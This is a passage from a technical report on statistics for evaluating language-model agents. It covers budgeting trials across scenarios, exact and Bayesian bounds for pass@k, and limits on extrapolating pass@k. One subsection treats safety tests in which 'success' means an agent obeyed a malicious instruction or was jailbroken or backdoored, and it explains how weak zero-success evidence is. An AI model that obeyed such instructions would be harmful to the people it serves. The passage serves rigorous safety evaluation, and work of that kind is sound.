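On biology questions, reasoning appeared to lower Llama 3 8B's score by 17.4 points, with an interval of 14.8 to 19.9. But the grading program couldn't extract an answer from 31% of the model's reasoned responses, compared with 2% of its direct ones, and it counted these responses as wrong. Much of the drop may therefore be due to formatting. Resampling can't reveal this, because the same grading error recurs in every resample.

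### Dividing a budget between scenarios and trials

The ICC also determines how much repeated trials can help. Compared with one trial per scenario, n trials multiply the width of an interval for mean accuracy by

√[(1 + (n − 1) × ICC) / n].

However many trials the evaluator adds, this factor can't fall below √ICC.

| ICC | 3 trials | 5 trials | 20 trials | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (Indeed's simulation) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
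| 0.304 (lowest GAIA value) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.48 (ClawsBench pilot) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.744 (Zhou and colleagues' median) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Setting aside the work of creating scenarios, a fixed number of trials is best spread over as many scenarios as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 scenarios with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 scenarios with 40 trials each. Their example assumes that v is five times w, which means an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. At the lowest ICC they measured, 0.304, the reduction would still be 61%.

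Their recommended standard error doesn't reflect this reasoning, because it treats all the trials as independent. With their 64 trials per question, it would be about 4.5 times too small for new questions at an ICC of 0.304 and seven times too small at 0.774.

They also suggest trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too. Between agents with equal accuracy, a higher ICC does mean more consistent results. But an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every scenario has an ICC of 0, and it is clearly better than one that always solves half the scenarios and never solves the rest, which has an ICC of 1.

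Lowering the temperature can raise the ICC without making a benchmark more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The noise between trials disappears, but v triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, but repeated trials can no longer reduce it.

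For a comparison, the relevant ICC is that of the difference between two scores. It was 0.89 for Gemma's gain in mathematics, and running five trials instead of one narrowed the interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B's small loss, the ICC was 0.02 and five trials narrowed the interval by 54%. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one to ten trials per model could lower the smallest difference detectable 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

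Evaluators need some repeated trials to estimate the ICC. Indeed's engineers suggest starting with three or five. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 using all five runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for choosing which tasks to repeat before any results are in, which can skip some tasks to leave more runs for repeats. One run per task would be enough if every repeat gave the same result, but evaluators can't tell from a single run whether it would.

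Pass@k changes the calculation because it needs at least k trials per scenario, and its trial noise can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n. With 600 trials and k = 3, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 200 scenarios with three trials each give a standard error of 0.031, and 100 scenarios with six give 0.035. But if every scenario has p = 0.2, 200 scenarios with three trials give 0.035, while 60 scenarios with ten give 0.032. When scenarios are that similar, running more trials per scenario can reduce the standard error more than adding scenarios.

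## When no trial succeeds: exact and Bayesian intervals

If an agent fails all n trials of a scenario, every bootstrap resample of those trials gives a pass@k of 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Likewise, the interval runs from 1 to 1 if the agent succeeds in every trial. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, neither result proves that p is exactly 0 or 1.

An agent with p = 0.05 fails five trials in a row 77% of the time. The bootstrap interval then misses the true value, so its coverage can't exceed 23%. Resampling whole scenarios doesn't help if the agent failed every trial in the benchmark.

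### Exact bounds

An exact interval contains every value of p that the recorded count doesn't rule out. An agent with success probability p fails five independent trials with probability (1 − p)^5. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

If p were any higher, five failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Pass@k rises with p, so its upper bound follows directly. After n failures in n trials it is

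1 − 0.05^(k/n).

For n = 5 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. Five failures are therefore compatible with an agent that almost always succeeds within ten attempts.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.950 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

For more than about 30 trials, the upper bound on p is close to 3/n. When k equals n, the upper bound on pass@k is 0.95 however many trials the evaluator runs.

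Five successes in five trials give the mirror image. The lower bound on p is 0.55, and pass^10 could be as low as 0.0025.

The same method works for any number of successes. The usual two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% error on each side. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n. For one success in five trials it runs from 0.005 to 0.716, which puts pass@3 between 0.015 and 0.977. These intervals are wide because five trials contain little information.

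### When success means harm

In a safety test, a "success" may mean that the agent carried out an attack or obeyed a malicious instruction. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) lists safety evaluations that use pass@k, including tests of jailbreaks and backdoors. Pass@k suits these tests because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

A single success proves that the agent can do the harmful thing, but failures, however many there are, can only limit how likely it is within a stated number of attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that pass@10 is below 1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, and showing that pass@1000 is below 5% takes about 58,000. Reporting "0% in five trials" with a zero-width bootstrap interval would hide how weak the evidence is.

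Testing many scenarios gives a tighter bound on their average. If an agent fails all five trials at each of 20 scenarios, the upper bound on average pass@10 is 1 − 0.05^(10/100), or 0.26, the same as for 100 failures at one scenario. This bound holds even if the scenarios have different success probabilities. But one scenario can still be dangerous even if the average is low. Any single scenario was tested only five times, so its p could be as high as 0.45.

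These bounds apply only to the agent and conditions in the test. A more persistent attacker or a better harness may raise p.

### A Bayesian version of mean accuracy

Bayesian methods also avoid an interval of zero width. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before the trials. Updating the prior with the results gives the posterior, which describes what the evaluator should believe afterwards. A 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing p.

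Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with the posterior mean of the average success probability. By default they use a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a scenario with c successes in n trials, the posterior mean is then

(c + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With 0 successes in 5 trials, it is 1/7, or 0.143. Averaging over scenarios gives

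(1 + n × mean accuracy) / (n + 2).

If every model has the same number of trials, this formula ranks the models in the same order as mean accuracy, and the Bayesian method adds a measure of uncertainty. If the numbers of trials differ, the order can change, because a model that fails every trial scores 0.143 after 5 trials per scenario and 0.012 after 80.

The posterior variance for one scenario is m(1 − m)/(n + 3), where m is its posterior mean. Adding these variances over the M scenarios and dividing by M² gives the variance of the average. For the table of five scenarios at the start of this report, the estimate is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.083, which describes uncertainty about those five scenarios only.

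The method also handles graded answers. Each trial falls into one of several categories, such as correct, partly correct or refused, and the evaluator gives each category a weight. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of the categories.

### How quickly rankings settle

Hariri and colleagues tested how many trials are needed to rank 11 models. They ran 80 trials per question on four sets of competition mathematics problems and used the ranking by mean accuracy over all 80 as the reference. They resampled the trials 100,000 times and recorded how many trials it took for each metric's ranking to match the reference and keep matching it.

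On the HMMT 2025 problems, the Bayesian ranking settled after an average of 44.2 trials, compared with about 69.5 for the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking didn't settle within 80 trials, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption lists it as converging. With 20 models, no ranking settled on any of the four sets in the worst resamples.

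Much of this is due to pairs of models with similar accuracy. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true mean accuracies of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 trials per question, the better model ranked higher only 83.7% of the time, and it took about 199 trials to be 95% confident in the order. The paper therefore recommends letting models share a rank when the data can't separate them, which reduced 20 ranks to 11 on AIME 2025.

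The best defence of pass@k is that it measures something other than mean accuracy. The test used mean accuracy as the reference ranking, which favoured the Bayesian score because that score always ranks agents in the same order as mean accuracy. Pass@k can rank two agents differently even with unlimited trials, as the comparison of agents A and B showed, so a failure to match the reference may reflect a real difference between the metrics instead of noise.

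Noise is still part of the explanation. In a simulation of 11 models with known success probabilities, all the metrics eventually produced the same ranking, but pass@k took longer to reach it. One reason is that pass@k compresses differences between strong models. For example, agents with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 on every scenario have pass@8 scores of 0.996 and 0.999. The experiments support using mean accuracy to rank models by typical performance, but they give someone who can check eight answers no reason to prefer it.

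The paper also states, incorrectly, that pass@k has no closed-form variance and needs a bootstrap. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance, which appears in the HumanEval section.

### How much the prior decides

The same posterior can give an estimate of pass@k. With a uniform prior and 0 successes in n trials, the posterior mean of pass@k is k/(n + k + 1). For n = 5 and k = 10, this is 10/16, or 0.625, even though the agent failed all five trials.

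Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It adds an imaginary half success and half failure, and lowers the estimate to 0.41. An evaluator who thinks the scenario may be impossible could instead give p = 0 a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly.

| Prior | Mean of p after 0 of 5 | Mean of pass@10 | 95% upper bound on pass@10 |
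|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.143 | 0.625 | 0.993 |
| Jeffreys | 0.083 | 0.413 | 0.974 |
| Half on p = 0, half uniform | 0.020 | 0.089 | 0.826 |

The estimates of pass@10 differ by a factor of seven, although the data are the same in each row. A uniform prior on p favors high values of pass@10, with an average of 0.91 before the first trial. After 100 failures, the uniform and Jeffreys estimates are still 0.090 and 0.046.

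The uniform and Jeffreys priors also assign zero probability to p = 0 exactly. After five failures, the two-sided 95% credible interval for p under the uniform prior runs from 0.004 to 0.46, and it excludes zero only because of the prior.

Averaging over scenarios makes this worse. Suppose an agent fails all five trials in each of 100 scenarios. With a separate uniform prior for each scenario, the average success probability has a posterior mean of 0.143 and a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.17. The exact upper bound from the same 500 failures is 0.006. Together, the 100 priors amount to a firm belief that the average p is near 0.5, and five trials per scenario are too few to overturn it. Using these priors is harmless when ranking models with equal numbers of trials, but it would badly overstate a rare risk.

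Evaluators can base the prior on earlier data instead. In another simulation, Hariri and colleagues used trials of an older model version as the prior for its successor. A few old trials per question improved the ranking when there were few new ones. With 16 old trials per question, the prior helped at first but hurt the ranking as new trials accumulated, because the old results still carried too much weight.

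The other scenarios in the benchmark can also supply the prior. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate the distribution of success probabilities from all the tasks and use it as the prior for each one. A scenario with five failures gets a low estimate if most scenarios are very hard, and a higher one if many have a moderate p. Tironi and colleagues' smooth distribution, described in the cybersecurity section, pools information in a similar way.

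### Why the data do not fix pass@k for k above n

If an evaluator runs one trial per scenario, pooling the results reveals only the average of p, no matter how many scenarios there are. Suppose agent A has p = 0.5 on every scenario, while agent B has p = 1 on half the scenarios and p = 0 on the rest. Pass@2 is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, but single trials can't distinguish them because both agents succeed half the time. A second trial on each scenario would distinguish them, because B's two results would always agree.

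The same limit applies for larger n. The chance of c successes in n trials is a polynomial in p of degree n, so counting successes across many scenarios lets us estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves powers up to p^k. If k is larger than n, the data don't determine the averages of the powers above p^n.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that for every k above n, two distributions of p can give the same distribution of success counts but different pass@k. Particular counts can be exceptions. For example, if an agent ran two trials on each of unlimited scenarios and never had one success and one failure in the same scenario, every p would be 0 or 1 and pass@k would be the same for all k. In general, though, adding scenarios only makes the known averages more precise,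 while adding trials per scenario reveals new ones. The earlier advice to spread trials over many scenarios therefore doesn't apply to extrapolation.

Pahan Dewasurendra's 2026 paper on forecasting pass@k, which Milletarì and Kundu cite, has the apt title *Extrapolation is an assumption*.

### What pooling can recover

Singh and Singh calculated how wide the remaining range is, using public data with 10,000 trials per problem. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones and found the lowest and highest pass@1000 that would produce the same distribution of success counts. The table shows their failure rates converted to pass@1000. The third and fourth columns assume unlimited problems. The last column gives a typical exact 95% interval with the actual number of problems, which ranges from 127 to 140.

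| Problems and model | From 10,000 trials | 16 trials, unlimited problems | 64 trials, unlimited problems | 16 trials, actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.933 | 0.832–0.999 | 0.932–0.934 | 0.583–1.000 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.969 | 0.924–1.000 | 0.968–0.969 | 0.725–1.000 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.998 | 0.995–0.998 | 0.998 | 0.957–1.000 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 0.287 | 0.225–0.497 | 0.287 | 0.101–1.000 |

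The ranges are very narrow with 64 trials and unlimited problems, but with 16 trials and a real benchmark, the data give little more than a lower limit. The exact interval is deliberately simple and uses only the share of problems with no success in n trials, which estimates 1 − pass@n. If s is the true pass@n, then pass@k for a larger k must lie between s and 1 − (1 − s)^(k/n). An interval that used the full distribution of counts would be narrower.

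A problem that the model never solves in 10,000 trials may still have a small, nonzero success probability. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems were never solved. Taking their success probabilities as zero gives the pass@1000 of 0.287 in the table, while using the Jeffreys prior for every problem gives 0.322.

A fitted distribution can provide an estimate when no trial succeeds, but its shape is an assumption. Singh and Singh tested the beta distribution, a common choice. On GSM8K it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the data implied about 0.2%. Nearly all of the 0.2% came from one problem with 13 successes in 10,000 trials. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to those easy problems couldn't represent a single very hard one. The error in pass@1000 was only 0.2 percentage points, so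 it matters mainly to people who care about rare failures.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses more of the data without assuming a shape. For a series of thresholds j, the method takes the share of scenarios with at least j successes. It then considers every possible distribution of p and keeps those whose predicted shares are all within

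√(2LV/M) + L/(3M)

of the observed ones. Here V is the variance that the candidate distribution predicts for a single scenario's result at that threshold, averaged over scenarios. L is the natural logarithm of 40 times the number of thresholds, which allows for testing all of them at 95% confidence. The lowest and highest pass@k among the remaining distributions form the interval.

The method rules out more candidates when most scenarios have p near 0 or 1, because V is then small. Its coverage is at least 95% for any fixed set of scenarios and any number of trials. The limits were very conservative in simulations, where the true distribution fell outside them in at most 0.2% of experiments.

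Ye applied the method to two mathematics models with 128 trials on each of 1,060 problems. One was a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, and the other was the same model after reinforcement learning.

| Quantity | Distilled model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with p of at least 0.5 | 0.569–0.653 | 0.670–0.724 |
| Pass@1024 | 0.885–1.000 | 0.865–0.996 |
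| Share of problems with p above 0 | 0.891–1.000 | 0.871–1.000 |

The data show that reinforcement learning increased the share of problems the model solves at least half the time, but not whether it changed pass@1024, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.135 to 0.112. The upper limits for pass@1024 itself are at or near 1 because any problem without a success in 128 trials may still have a small positive p.

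A bootstrap over problems gave a much narrower pass@1024 interval for the distilled model, 0.871 to 0.909. Every resample used the plug-in estimate, which treats a problem with no observed successes as impossible. In Ye's simulations of a closely related quantity, such intervals had coverage clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 settings.

When k is far above n, Ye recommends reporting only the lower bound, or a fitted forecast with its assumptions stated. The lower bound is useful to a developer who wants to demonstrate an agent's abilities, but a safety evaluator needs the upper bound to show what the agent can't do, and in Ye's example that bound rules out almost nothing.
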